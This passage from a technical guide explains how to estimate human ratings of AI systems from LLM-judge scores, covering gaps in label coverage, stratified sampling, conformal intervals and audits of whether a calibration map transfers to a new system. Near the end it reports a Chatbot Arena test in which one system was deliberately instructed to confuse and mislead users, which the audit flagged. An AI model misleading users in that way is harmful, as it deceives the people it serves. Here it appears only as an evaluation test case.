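The company could also build the restriction into the product by running the judge on each of B's responses before a user sees it, and sending A's response instead whenever B's scores below 0.40. Users would then see hardly any responses at unlabelled scores, so the company could make a claim about everything users see rather than about 85% of the responses. B's covered responses would still contribute 0.578 to the mean, and A's replacements, which score at least 0.40, would have an expected rating of at least 0.45. The combined system's mean would therefore be at least 0.578 + 0.15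 × 0.45 = 0.6455, which is above A's 0.63 before allowing for sampling error. This assumes that A's map holds on the prompts where B's responses score below 0.40, which may be unusually hard. Running the combined system would also take extra time and computing.

### Intervals for single responses

Some teams need a range for the rating of a single response, for instance to decide whether a person should check it. The *CJE* documentation refers them to conformal methods, which turn past errors into an interval. The simplest version takes 200 labelled responses not used to fit the map, computes the absolute difference between label and prediction for each, and finds the 191st smallest difference. The interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus that difference. If the new response comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank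 among the 201 errors, so the interval contains the rating at least 95% of the time.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* notes that this guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping labelled and new responses wouldn't change the probabilities. A's and B's responses aren't exchangeable. With errors as large as A's, a response from B that scores 0.15 would get an interval of the clamped 0.45 plus or minus about 0.39, the same width as for any other response. At worst, the intervals could miss the ratings of all 150 low-scoring responses. Even with 95% coverage for the rest, they would then contain only about 0.85 × 95% ≈ 81% of B's ratings.

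A weighted version corrects for a change in the mix of scores. It weights each labelled response and the new response by how common its score is in B divided by how common it is in A. If the new response holds more than 5% of the total weight, the labelled errors don't determine where the 95% point lies, and the interval has to be the whole rating scale. With 200 labels and 85% of B's responses covered, the labelled weights add up to about 170, so this happens wherever a score is more than about nine times as common in B as in A. Where A has no responses, the ratio is infinite and the only valid interval is 0 to 1, which doesn't help in deciding which responses to check.

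In practice, software estimates the ratio with a smooth model, which may return a finite number even where A has no responses. The interval will then look informative, but its width will come from the model. The paper proposes weighting on a small set of features that explain the judge's errors instead of on the full text, and reports interval coverage closer to the target when the system or topic changes. Using fewer features makes overlap easier to achieve, but the labelled data must still include responses with features similar to those of the new responses.

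### A model report for B

With these numbers, the team could write:

> Nobody has rated B's responses yet. We estimate mean ratings from the judge's scores, using a map fitted to 200 human ratings of A's responses. We assume that the map also holds for B and that expected ratings never fall as the judge's score rises. Under those assumptions, B's mean rating is between 0.58 and 0.65, or between 0.55 and 0.67 with 95% confidence allowing for sampling error. A's mean is 0.63 (0.60 to 0.66). B's range is wide because 150 of its 1,000 responses score below 0.30, and we have no ratings for responses that score below 0.40. B is better than A only if people would rate those 150 responses above 0.35 on average, so we do not rank the two systems. The difference, B minus A, is between −0.07 and 0.03 with 95% confidence. If ratings can be high where the judge's score is low, B's mean could be as high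 as 0.73 before sampling error.

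## Collecting labels where they are missing

To fill the gap in B's labels, people have to rate some of its 150 low-scoring responses. Thirty ratings are enough to change which system looks better, as long as the team picks the responses at random and records how it picked them.

### A labelling plan

1. Divide the new system's responses into bins by judge score.
2. Set a minimum number of labels for every bin that holds more than a negligible share of the responses.
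3. In each bin that falls short, draw responses at random until the bin reaches the minimum.
4. Record each response's selection probability, which is the number drawn from its bin divided by the number of responses in the bin.
5. Have people rate the drawn responses without seeing the judge's scores.
6. Refit the map and repeat the counts.

B's three lowest bins contain 50 responses each. With a minimum of ten labels per bin, the team needs 30 labels, and each response in these bins has a selection probability of 10/50 = 0.2. The easiest way to draw the sample is to put each bin's responses in random order and take the first ten. If the team wants more labels later, it can continue down the same lists.

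The minimum of ten is a judgement call. If ten random responses from a bin are all acceptable, as many as 26% of the bin could still be bad (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 labels, that figure drops to about 10%. Very small samples also make the error bars unreliable, because a standard deviation computed from as few as two labels may be far from the true one. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested sampling plans on datasets that people had already labelled in full, revealing only the labels each plan would have collected. With 100 labels spread over ten score bins, the 95% intervals for one question-answering system contained the true mean only 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bins, or fewer if the budget is small.

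Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores. A rater who knows that the judge gave a response 0.1 may rate it lower, which would inflate the agreement between the labels and the judge. Mixing the low-scoring responses with ordinary ones from both systems also helps, since thirty poor responses in a row could shift a rater's standards. The instructions should be the same as for A's 200 labels.

Once the team has labeled ten random responses in the lowest bin, on average about four of B's responses will still score below the lowest-scoring labeled one, so the out-of-range share falls from 15% to about 0.4%. The team should plot the new labels before refitting. If they average above 0.45, ratings don't rise with the score there, and isotonic regression would hide this by merging the new labels with A's lowest-scoring ones. In that case, using the bin averages directly is better.

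### Why the draw has to be random

When the team draws ten of a bin's 50 responses at random, every response has the same chance of a label. Averaged over all possible draws, the mean of the ten labels equals the mean the bin would have if people rated all of it. This is true however much the ratings vary within the bin, and whatever the reason. To get the system's mean, the team weights each bin by its share of the responses:

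V̂ = Σ (N_b / N) · ȳ_b

N_b is the number of responses in bin b, N is the total, and ȳ_b is the average label in the bin. Liu and colleagues call this the stratified human mean. The judge's scores only determine each response's bin, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Hand-picking removes this guarantee. Suppose an engineer chooses the 30 low-scoring responses that best illustrate B's problems, and people rate them 0.05 on average. B's mean would come out at 0.586. If the engineer instead chose 30 that looked salvageable, and they averaged 0.40, B's mean would come out at 0.638 and B would beat A. The mistake would not be visible in the data, and hand-picking 60 responses instead of 30 would not help. According to the *CJE* documentation, ratings from users who choose to leave feedback carry the same risk. Engineers can still study interesting failures, but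 they should keep those labels out of the calibration data.

### What thirty labels change

Suppose the 30 random labels average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25. B's mean is then

0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.608

The average of the 30 labels has a standard error of 0.25/√30 ≈ 0.046. Because these responses make up only 15% of B's total, they add 0.007 to the standard error of B's mean, or about ±0.013 to its 95% interval. Without the labels, B's mean could only be narrowed to a range of width 0.0675, even assuming that ratings rise with the score.

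A's mean is 0.63, so B now ranks below A. Clamping had put B above A, with a mean of 0.646. The 95% interval for the low-scoring responses runs from 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes both the 0.45 that clamping assigned them and the 0.35 at which B would tie with A.

But even with the new labels, the team can't quite conclude that B is worse. The difference, B minus A, is −0.022 with a standard error of about 0.013 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.004). About half of the variance comes from the limited number of scored responses, 200 for A and 1,000 for B. The rest comes in roughly equal parts from A's labels and the 30 new ones. Labelling all 150 low-scoring responses would only narrow the interval to −0.045 to 0.001. If the judge instead scored 5,000 responses from each system, with the same distribution of scores, the interval would be −0.041 to −0.003. Once the score range that lacked labels has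 some, collecting more scores may be the cheapest way to settle the comparison.

Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root law for this trade-off. In its simplest form, suppose that scoring n responses leaves a variance of a/n and labelling m of them leaves a variance of b/m. If a score costs c_S and a label costs c_Y, the cheapest mix is

m/n = √( (b/a) · (c_S/c_Y) )

If a = b and a label costs 16 times as much as a score, the team should buy one label for every four scores. The balance differs between studies. In the Arena experiment, with 5% of responses labelled, about 90% of the variance came from estimating the map, so more labels would have helped most.

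Missing labels can undo the gain. If raters decline to rate five of the 30 responses, the missing ratings could be anything from 0 to 1, which leaves B's mean uncertain by 0.15 × 5/30 = 0.025, more than the difference between the two systems. Replacing the five with responses that raters are willing to rate would bring back the selection problem.

### Weighting labels by their selection probability

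The estimate of 0.608 still relies on A's map for B's other 850 responses. Suppose the team also labels a random 85 of them, and the mean of those labels is 0.68.

| B's responses | Number | Labels | Selection probability | Weight | Mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.30 | 150 | 30 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Scores from 0.40 to 0.90 | 850 | 85 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |

The team now has 115 labels for B, and someone might simply average them:

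(30 × 0.20 + 85 × 0.68) / 115 ≈ 0.555

This is too low, because low-scoring responses make up 26% of the labels but only 15% of B's output. Each label has to count for the number of responses it represents, which is 1 divided by its selection probability:

(30 × 5 × 0.20 + 85 × 10 × 0.68) / 1,000 = 0.608

The unweighted average is off by 0.053, compared with 0.038 for clamping. A team that uses the unweighted average could therefore collect the right labels and still get a worse estimate than before.

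The residual correction needs the same weights. In its general form, it divides each residual by the selection probability the team recorded for that response. The clamped map predicts 0.45 for the low-scoring responses, and their labels average 0.25 lower. If the map is right for the other responses, the correction is 30 × 5 × (−0.25) / 1,000 = −0.0375, which lowers the clamped estimate from 0.6455 to 0.608. With the straight-line map, the estimate starts at 0.6155 and the correction is −0.0075, which also gives 0.608. Once a random sample of the gap is labeled, the way the map extrapolates hardly affects the corrected estimate. Without the weights, the average residual would be −0.065, and the corrected estimate from the clamped map would be 0.580.

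According to its documentation, *CJE*'s simple function for the mean of a single sample assumes every response had the same chance of being labeled and accepts no weights. Teams with unequal selection probabilities have to use the main function and supply the probabilities. Storing these in the same file as the labels is safest, because an analyst who later receives only the scores and ratings can't tell that one group was twice as likely to be chosen.

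### Dividing the labels among the bins

With a fixed budget, the team has to decide how many labels each bin gets. If W_b is a bin's share of the responses, σ_b the standard deviation of its labels and n_b the number of labels, the variance of the stratified mean is approximately

Σ W_b² σ_b² / n_b

Neyman allocation, a standard result in survey sampling, minimises this by assigning labels in proportion to W_b σ_b. A bin gets more labels if it is large or if its ratings vary a lot.

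Suppose the team buys 100 labels for B, and the standard deviation is 0.25 for the low-scoring responses and 0.15 for the others. Multiplying each group's share of the responses by its standard deviation gives 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for the low-scoring responses and 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for the others. The low-scoring responses therefore get 0.0375/0.165 ≈ 23% of the labels.

| Design | Low-scoring labels | Other labels | Standard error of B's mean | Standard error of the low-scoring mean |
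|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 100 random labels | about 15 | about 85 | 0.0241 | about 0.065 |
| Proportional to share | 15 | 85 | 0.0169 | 0.065 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 0.0188 | 0.035 |
| Neyman | 23 | 77 | 0.0165 | 0.052 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply dividing the responses into two groups. A proportional design needs only about 105 labels to match 100 under Neyman allocation, while an equal split needs 130. Of the four designs, an equal split is the best for learning about the low-scoring responses, which is useful if later systems also score in that range.

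Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that nobody knows before collecting labels, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than an equal split would. If the team assumed that ratings of low-scoring responses had a standard deviation of only 0.05, it would give those responses only 6 labels, and the standard error of B's mean would rise to 0.020.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On datasets of human preferences, sampling without score bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling within ten bins. For one of the 19 question-answering systems they studied, the error was nearly three times as high. With ten bins, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins already used most of the useful information in the scores.

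They also tried setting the number of labels per bin from the judge's own uncertainty. Across the 19 systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The method worked well for a system whose five lowest bins all had identical human labels, since it moved labels from those bins to ones where people's ratings differed. It failed for a system where the judge was almost certain that the top-scoring answers were good, which cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of those answers. For a team without relevant past labels, they recommend proportional sampling within score bins. This would give a bin with 2% of the responses only two labels out of 100, so a team worried about gaps should also set a minimum number of labels per bin.

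The best allocation for estimating each system's mean may not be the best for choosing between systems. The uncertainty-based design reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems at 250 labels each, but it led to the wrong winner more often (14.2% of the time with 100 labels per system, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling). A comparison depends on the error in the difference between two means, and some of that error cancels when raters label both systems' answers to the same questions.

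In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine binning with a residual correction. They divide responses into ten equal-sized groups by judge score, correct the judge's average separately in each group, and weight the groups by their shares. They prove that in large samples, with proportional sampling, this is never less precise than the same correction without groups. Their optimal allocation is Neyman's, but uses the standard deviation of the judge's errors instead of the standard deviation of the labels. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave about the same precision as 600 without the judge. They set the allocation from the judge's confidence, the same kind of shortcut that worked poorly in some of the later tests.

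If B's own scores define the ten groups, its 100 lowest-scoring responses would form their own group, so the gap would be certain to get labels. Using A's scores instead would mix all of B's low-scoring responses with those that score just above 0.40.

Records can also be grouped by something other than score. GLIDE's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a Python library for this kind of estimation, uses 568 records of AI agents at work that experts had marked safe or unsafe, grouped into five application areas. Using the judge and 100 labels allocated across these areas, the estimate was as precise as one from 157 labels without a judge. This design gave narrower intervals than sampling uniformly or choosing records by the judge's uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee labels at every score.

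### Choosing individual responses by expected error

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each item its own selection probability, π, instead of setting quotas for bins, and uses the same residual correction. The best probabilities are proportional to the size of the error the model is likely to make, so labeling focuses on items the model probably gets wrong. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method in some cases saved 80% or more of the labels that conventional sampling needed.

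The method is weak where label coverage is poor, because the team would have to predict the map's errors from past labels, and A's labels contain no information about errors at scores below 0.40. A model trained on them might predict small errors there. The sampling plan would then give B's low-scoring responses almost no chance of a label, leaving the gap it was meant to close.

Zrnic and Candès protect against bad error predictions by mixing their probabilities with uniform ones:

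π = (1 − τ) · π_error + τ · (budget / n)

With 100 labels for 1,000 responses and τ = 0.5, every response has at least a 5% chance of getting a label. B's low-scoring responses would get at least 7.5 labels on average, and the chance of their getting none would be below 0.05%. But 7.5 labels are too few to estimate their mean well, so the team would still want to set a minimum number of labels in the gap.

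Later work mostly tries to make the method less sensitive to bad error predictions. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy, and proposes a more robust version. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into selection probabilities. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach to statistics that compare several items at a time and keeps the uniform component.

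These methods have not yet shown much advantage over simple score bins for estimating a mean with a judge. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust version to their question-answering data, where it beat uniform sampling with the same estimator for 18 of 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score bins for only four. It also exceeded its budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels.

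### Using early labels to plan later ones

A team can also label a small pilot sample, then give more of the remaining labels to the bins where the pilot ratings vary most. This creates a subtle bias if the team averages all the labels in each bin. A bin whose pilot ratings happen to be nearly identical gets few further labels, so any error in the pilot has a large influence on the final average, whereas in a bin whose pilot ratings vary widely, many new labels dilute the error.

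In the question-answering tests by Liu and colleagues, this bias reached 1.8 percentage points, and 95% intervals contained the true mean only 75% to 91% of the time. They contained it 94% to 95% of the time when the judge's scores alone determined the allocation. One unbiased alternative counts each pilot label only for its own response and uses the later random labels to estimate the rest of the bin. Under proportional sampling, its mean squared error was about 19% higher than that of a plain one-stage design. Averaging the pilot-based plan with the score-based one reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight setups on the preference data, and the intervals were still too narrow. A team that needs a trustworthy interval should fix its quotas in advance.

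Lee and colleagues use a pilot to plan labels for a pass/fail judge. Their method divides labels between responses that people consider correct and responses that they consider incorrect. It starts with about ten of each, estimates the judge's error rate on each kind, and then aims for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √(e₀/e₁)

m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses to label, p is the judge's pass rate, and e₀ and e₁ are its error rates on incorrect and correct responses. Take the judge from before, which passes 30% of incorrect responses and fails 10% of correct ones. If only 10% of a system's responses are correct, the judge passes 36% of them. With 200 labels, the formula gives 151 to incorrect responses and 49 to correct ones, which makes the interval about 18% shorter than an even split.

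Nobody knows whether people will consider a response correct until somebody has labelled it, so the method suits teams with an archive of known answers better than a team like B's. An archive selected this way also distorts the calibration map. If 90% of a system's responses are correct, people would accept 96% of those that this judge passes. In a labelled set with 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses, they would accept 75% of those it passes. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by using error rates instead of the map. A team that wants the map has to weight the labels. In an example from the *CJE* documentation, an archive kept 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, so each positive case gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each negative one 1/0.2 = 5.

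### Judges that almost always pass

If a judge fails only 2% of responses, a random sample of 100 responses for human labeling has a 13% chance of including none that the judge failed, so the team should sample passes and fails separately.

The number of fails to label depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose the judge fails 20 of 1,000 responses, and people would accept 20% of those and 95% of the 980 passes. The true acceptance rate is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.935. Neyman allocation for estimating this overall rate assigns only about 4 of 100 labels to the fails, because they make up just 2% of the responses. Even a completely wrong acceptance rate for the fails could change the overall estimate by at most 0.02.

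The best allocation for estimating the difference between f(pass) and f(fail) is proportional to the standard deviations, whatever the shares of passes and fails. The standard deviations are about 0.40 for fails and 0.22 for passes, so 65 of the 100 labels should go to fails. The judge would have to score about 3,250 responses to find that many fails. *CJE* includes a planning tool for judges like this, in which users choose between these two goals.

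Labelling all 20 fails and 80 random passes is a reasonable compromise. The standard error of the overall acceptance rate is 0.024, compared with 0.022 for the best allocation, and the team also learns how people rate the fails. The overall rate has to be a weighted average, in which each labelled fail counts for one response and each labelled pass counts for 12.25. A plain average of the 100 labels would give an acceptance rate of 0.80 instead of 0.935.

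In this example, the judge passes 49 bad responses and rejects 16. A team that reviews only the rejected responses would never see those 49.

### When to stop

The team can estimate in advance how many labels a gap needs. If a share q of the responses is uncovered, and their labels have a standard deviation of σ, keeping the gap's contribution to the 95% interval within ±h takes about

n = (1.96 · q · σ / h)²

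With σ = 0.25, this gives:

| Uncovered share | Labels for ±0.02 | Labels for ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 14 | 54 |
| 30% | 54 | 216 |

The number of labels needed grows with the square of the uncovered share, so a small gap takes few labels to close. The smallest numbers in the table are too low to rely on alone, so the plan also sets a minimum per bin. If the team doesn't know how much the ratings vary, it can use σ = 0.5, the largest possible value on a scale from 0 to 1, which multiplies the numbers in the table by four.

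A workable rule is to stop labelling when every bin with at least 1% of the system's responses has ten labels and the gap adds no more than h to the interval, where h is well below the smallest difference that would affect the decision. With h = 0.02, 30 labels are enough for B, a number set by the minimum of ten per bin. The team doesn't need to collect any labels if bounds already settle the decision.

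The team shouldn't decide when to stop collecting labels based on which system is ahead. If it checks the comparison after each of five equal batches of labels and stops at the first significant result, two equally good systems will appear to differ about 14% of the time instead of 5%. It should either choose the number of labels in advance or use wider confidence intervals, such as 99% intervals for five checks.

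Once the gap has its minimum number of labels, further labels may be more useful elsewhere. The next label reduces the variance most in the bin where W_b σ_b / n_b is largest. This value is 0.15 × 0.25 / 30 = 0.00125 for B's low-scoring responses. For scores between 0.8 and 0.9, where A's map is based on 20 labels with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.155 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.00155. If the map transfers, the next label for estimating B's mean should go to the 0.8 to 0.9 bin. But when the team compares B with A, errors in the shared map partly cancel, so each bin is weighted by the difference between the two systems' shares. That difference is only 0.055 in the 0.8 to 0.9 bin, which gives 0.00055, so the low-scoring responses remain the best place for new labels until they have about 60.

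## Checking whether the map still holds for a new system

The team now has labels for B at every score B gets. A's map could still be wrong for B, because responses from two systems can have the same judge score and deserve different ratings. Suppose the judge rewards a confident tone, and B sounds confident even when it is wrong. A's responses with scores near 0.85 have an average human label of 0.81, but B's might average only 0.71. The team couldn't detect this difference by labeling more of A's responses.

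Landesberg and Narayan point out that this can happen even if both systems answer the same prompts. Changing the system changes the style of the responses, and the judge's biases depend on style.

### What transfer requires

The residual of a response is its human label minus the map's prediction. A map transfers to a system if the residuals average zero over all of that system's responses:

E[Y − f(S)] = 0

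A system's mean label equals its average prediction plus its average residual, so a level claim requires only that the average residual be zero. The map doesn't have to be right at every score. A map that is 0.05 too high for half of a system's responses and 0.05 too low for the other half still transfers, because the errors cancel in the mean.

A's labels can't be used to test this condition for B. They aren't a proper test for A either, because isotonic regression reproduces the mean of the labels it fits, so A's average residual is zero by construction.

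### The audit

1. Draw a random sample of the new system's responses. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 per system.
2. Have people rate them under the same instructions as before, and keep these labels out of the map.
3. Subtract the map's prediction from each label and average the differences, with weights if some responses had a higher chance of selection.
4. Test whether the true average could be zero, allowing for the number of systems under test.
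5. Break the residuals down by judge score.

If the team ignored step 2 and added B's labels to the map before testing it, the test would understate the error. Suppose A's map overrates B by 0.10 at every score from 0.40 to 0.90. A map fitted to A's 200 labels and 85 of B's would have an average residual of only about −0.07 on those 85 labels.

Landesberg and Narayan use a one-sample t-test for step 4. It divides the average residual by its standard error (the residuals' standard deviation divided by √n), and a result beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. They also recommend refitting the map repeatedly, leaving out a different part of its labels each time, so that the test allows for error in the map itself.

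Passing this test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the map's own error is negligible, audits of different sizes perform as follows:

| Audit labels | 95% interval for the mean residual | Error the test detects 80% of the time | Same, when testing four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.055 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| 100 | ±0.039 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 200 | ±0.028 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

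Detecting an error of 0.02 with the same reliability would take nearly 800 labels. An older page for Landesberg and Narayan's software shows a sample audit with 48 labels, an average residual of 0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The audit passes, and according to the page, a pass means the calibration is still valid. But those labels are also compatible with a map that overrates the system by 0.05. The current *CJE* documentation lists "INCONCLUSIVE" as a possible verdict alongside "PASS" and "FAIL", and the software marks transfer as "NOT_CHECKED" until someone runs an audit.

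The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four systems, a hypothesis is rejected only if its p-value is below 0.0125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Landesberg and Narayan also allow, is less strict. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/K, and rejects the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values.

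Both corrections reduce false alarms, but a missed failure is worse here because it leads to a wrong claim about the system, while a false alarm only means collecting some extra labels. Correcting for more systems makes a bad map more likely to pass.

A safer approach is to choose a tolerable error in advance and accept the map only if the whole 95% interval lies within it. With a tolerance of 0.05, a perfect map would pass 80% of the time with about 170 labels. A tolerance of 0.02 would require over 1,000, so a team that needs that much accuracy may do better to use its labels to estimate the new system's mean directly.

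### Errors that cancel in the mean

The team can audit A's clamped map with the labels it collected for B. The residuals average zero for the 85 labels between 0.40 and 0.90 and −0.25 for the 30 below 0.30, which gave the weighted mean of −0.0375 in the last section. That mean has a standard error of about 0.020, so its 95% interval runs from −0.076 to 0.001.

A's map therefore narrowly passes the test, even though its error is large enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. For B's responses that score below 0.30, the average residual is more than five standard errors from zero, but noise in the other 85% of B's responses obscures this in the overall average.

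The next table shows average residuals for three systems with the same scores as B. The "gap" column matches B's actual labels, and the other two columns are alternatives.

| Judge score | Share of responses | A's labels | Gap | Changed relation | Both, cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | 15% | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.4–0.7 | 41.5% | 140 | 0 | 0 | +0.044 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 43.5% | 60 | 0 | −0.086 | +0.044 |
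| All | 100% | 200 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

In the last column, the map is wrong at every score and still transfers. Its errors cancel, so a claim about this system's mean on prompts like these still holds. But the errors no longer cancel when the mix of scores changes. If the developers fix most of the failures, so that only 5% of responses score below 0.30, the mean residual becomes 0.95 × 0.044 − 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ +0.03, and the map underrates the improved system. The same happens if the company intercepts low-scoring responses before users see them.

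Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in each tenth of the score range to catch errors that cancel out overall. With 100 labels, each tenth would have about ten, and a tenth's average residual would need to be about 0.18 from zero for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten separate tests at the 5% level would also have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. For a small audit, three groups chosen in advance are more useful: the scores where the old labels are absent or scarce, and the lower and upper halves of the rest.

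Even then, a small audit misses moderate errors. The residual of +0.044 in the last column is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero in each of the two upper groups, which have 85 labels between them.

### Telling a gap from a changed relation

The overall mean residual is about −0.04 in both the "gap" and "changed relation" columns, but the two problems need different repairs. If the residuals are large only where A has no labels, the team can add labels there and keep the rest of the map. If they are large in bins where A has dozens of labels, the map is probably right for A but wrong for B, and more labels from A would make it more precise for A without correcting it for B.

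Adding labels from the original system does not help you make this distinction when its scores leave a gap. In the example, A never scores below 0.30, so even a million labels on A's responses would not change the residual of −0.0375. Landesberg and Narayan are therefore wrong, when there is a gap, to suggest that a large enough labelled sample is sufficient. They split the mean residual into the difference between the two systems' true relations and the error in estimating the original system's relation. They write that the estimation error vanishes as labels accumulate, so the test comes to isolate failures of transfer.

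Where A has no responses at all, it has no relation between score and label from which B's could differ, so the team can conclude only that the map's extrapolation was wrong. In thinly labelled bins, the team should compare the residual with the map's own error as well as with the noise in the audit. If only four of A's labels support the map in a bin, their average has a standard error of 0.10, so a residual of −0.15 there could come from an error in the map or from a real difference between A and B.

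Residuals in well-labelled bins can also shift for reasons unrelated to the system, such as an update to the judge or a new, stricter group of raters. Landesberg and Narayan list this drift as a separate failure, which shows up as larger residuals on recent data than on older data. The team can check for it by including fresh responses from A in the batch that raters see. If A's new residuals average −0.08 and so do B's, the change of system didn't cause the shift.

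Plotting the residuals against response length can also help. If B's long responses have negative residuals and its short ones don't, a map that includes length may transfer even if one based on the score alone doesn't.

### When the share of good responses changes

One very common change in the relation between judge scores and human labels can occur even when there are labels at every score and the judge treats both systems identically.

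Take the earlier judge that passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, and suppose the labelled set comes from a system that is right only 30% of the time. Of 1,000 responses, the judge passes 270 correct and 210 incorrect ones, so f(pass) = 270/480 ≈ 0.56. It fails 30 correct and 490 incorrect ones, so f(fail) = 30/520 ≈ 0.06. The new system is right half the time, and the judge passes 60% of its responses. The map then gives

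0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.06 ≈ 0.36

when the truth is 0.50. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but a pass from the better system is more likely to be deserved. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

P(correct | score) = P(score | correct) × P(correct) / P(score)

The map estimates the left-hand side, which depends on how common correct responses are.

Misclassification correction, which Lee and colleagues use, avoids this problem because it relies on the judge's error rates. If θ is the share of correct responses, solving 0.3 + 0.6θ = 0.60 gives θ = 0.50, whatever the mix of correct and incorrect responses in the labelled set.

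Lee and colleagues compared several estimators in a simulation with this same judge, holding the test accuracy at 0.50 and varying the accuracy in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75. Only misclassification correction stayed unbiased. When the labelled set's accuracy is 0.25, the map's estimate works out at about 0.32. A residual correction, which adds the labelled set's average of label minus verdict to the raw pass rate, gives 0.40, so it doesn't help either if its labels come from a different population.

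Landesberg and Narayan ran a similar experiment on real data, and their own method, CJE, did worse than misclassification correction. They used 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with users' preferences as labels and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge. About 51% of the test labels were positive. CJE's estimates were too low by 0.14 when 30% of the calibration labels were positive, and too high by 0.14 when 70% were. The bias of misclassification correction averaged less than 0.007 in size.

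The size of the bias follows from how informative the judge is. If the map is a straight line and the judge's average scores for good and for bad responses stay the same, then

estimate = old mean + R² × (new mean − old mean)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the calibration labels that the judge's scores explain. The map's estimate moves only part of the way from the old system's mean to the new one's. In the pass/fail example, R² is about 0.30, so the estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.36 instead of 0.50. The biases in the Arena experiment also correspond to an R² of roughly 0.3.

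Label coverage can't explain this result. Changing the balance of positive and negative labels changes how many labels each score has, but every score can still have some. In an audit, the residuals would have the same sign throughout. In the pass/fail example, they average +0.19 for passes and +0.07 for fails.

If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems of different quality, a map learned on one won't be accurate for the other unless the judge is perfect. The map will underrate a better system and overrate a worse one, which usually preserves the ranking but shrinks the difference. With an R² of 0.3, a true improvement of 0.10 would appear as 0.03, and a team that requires an improvement of at least 0.05 to switch would wrongly keep the old system.

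The map's advantage is precision. When the balance of labels matched, the typical error in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment was 0.009 for CJE and 0.032 for misclassification correction. In a related comparison on the same pairs, the 95% intervals extended 0.015 either side of the estimate for CJE and 0.136 for the correction. The correction reduces each score to a pass or a fail, which discards information, and then divides by the difference between the judge's pass rates on good and bad responses. That difference averaged 0.41, so the division magnifies errors in the pass rate about 2.4 times.

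The choice depends on which relation is more likely to stay fixed. Code is right or wrong before the judge sees it, so it is natural to assume that the judge's error rates are stable. For graded ratings, a stable map is plausible if the score captures most of what raters care about and the rest is noise. B's confident tone could break both assumptions, because it makes the judge more lenient towards B's bad responses in particular. With pass/fail labels, the team can compute both estimates, and a large disagreement between them is a good reason to label some of the new system's responses.

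### The Chatbot Arena audit

In their main Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5's ratings as the labels. They fitted the map on one base system, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and audited four others. One was a copy of the base system with a different random seed, one had a new system prompt, and one was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth, the "unhelpful" system, had instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

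At a threshold of 0.0125, the first three systems passed. The unhelpful system failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 and a p-value below 0.001.

Part of that −0.31 could come from missing or sparse labels. Judging by Sood's figures for the public sample, most of the unhelpful system's responses probably fell in a score range where the base system has few labels. The relation between scores and labels may also have changed. A base response might score 0.30 because it is incomplete, while an unhelpful one with the same score might be deliberately false, and GPT-5 could reasonably rate the false one lower.

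Rough arithmetic suggests that the map's estimate for this system was less accurate than the raw judge average. If the map's estimate was 0.48 and the true mean was about 0.17, as the earlier reading of the published figures suggests, its error was 0.31. Based on Sood's figures, the raw judge average was near 0.30 (0.54 below the base system's 0.84), an error of about 0.13. The map would produce this pattern if it pulled low scores up towards the base system's ratings, either because there were too few labels at those scores or because the labels came from better responses. The mean residual can't separate these explanations, but residuals by score could. The public sample includes small labelled sets for the other systems, so anyone can attempt a crude version of this check.

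The three passes are also weak evidence about label coverage. The copy is a useful check against false alarms, but it is hardly a new system. The other two systems had mean labels of about 0.75, close to the base system's, so they barely tested whether the map holds when quality changes. If few of their responses scored low, even a large error at the bottom of the scale would hardly affect their mean residuals.

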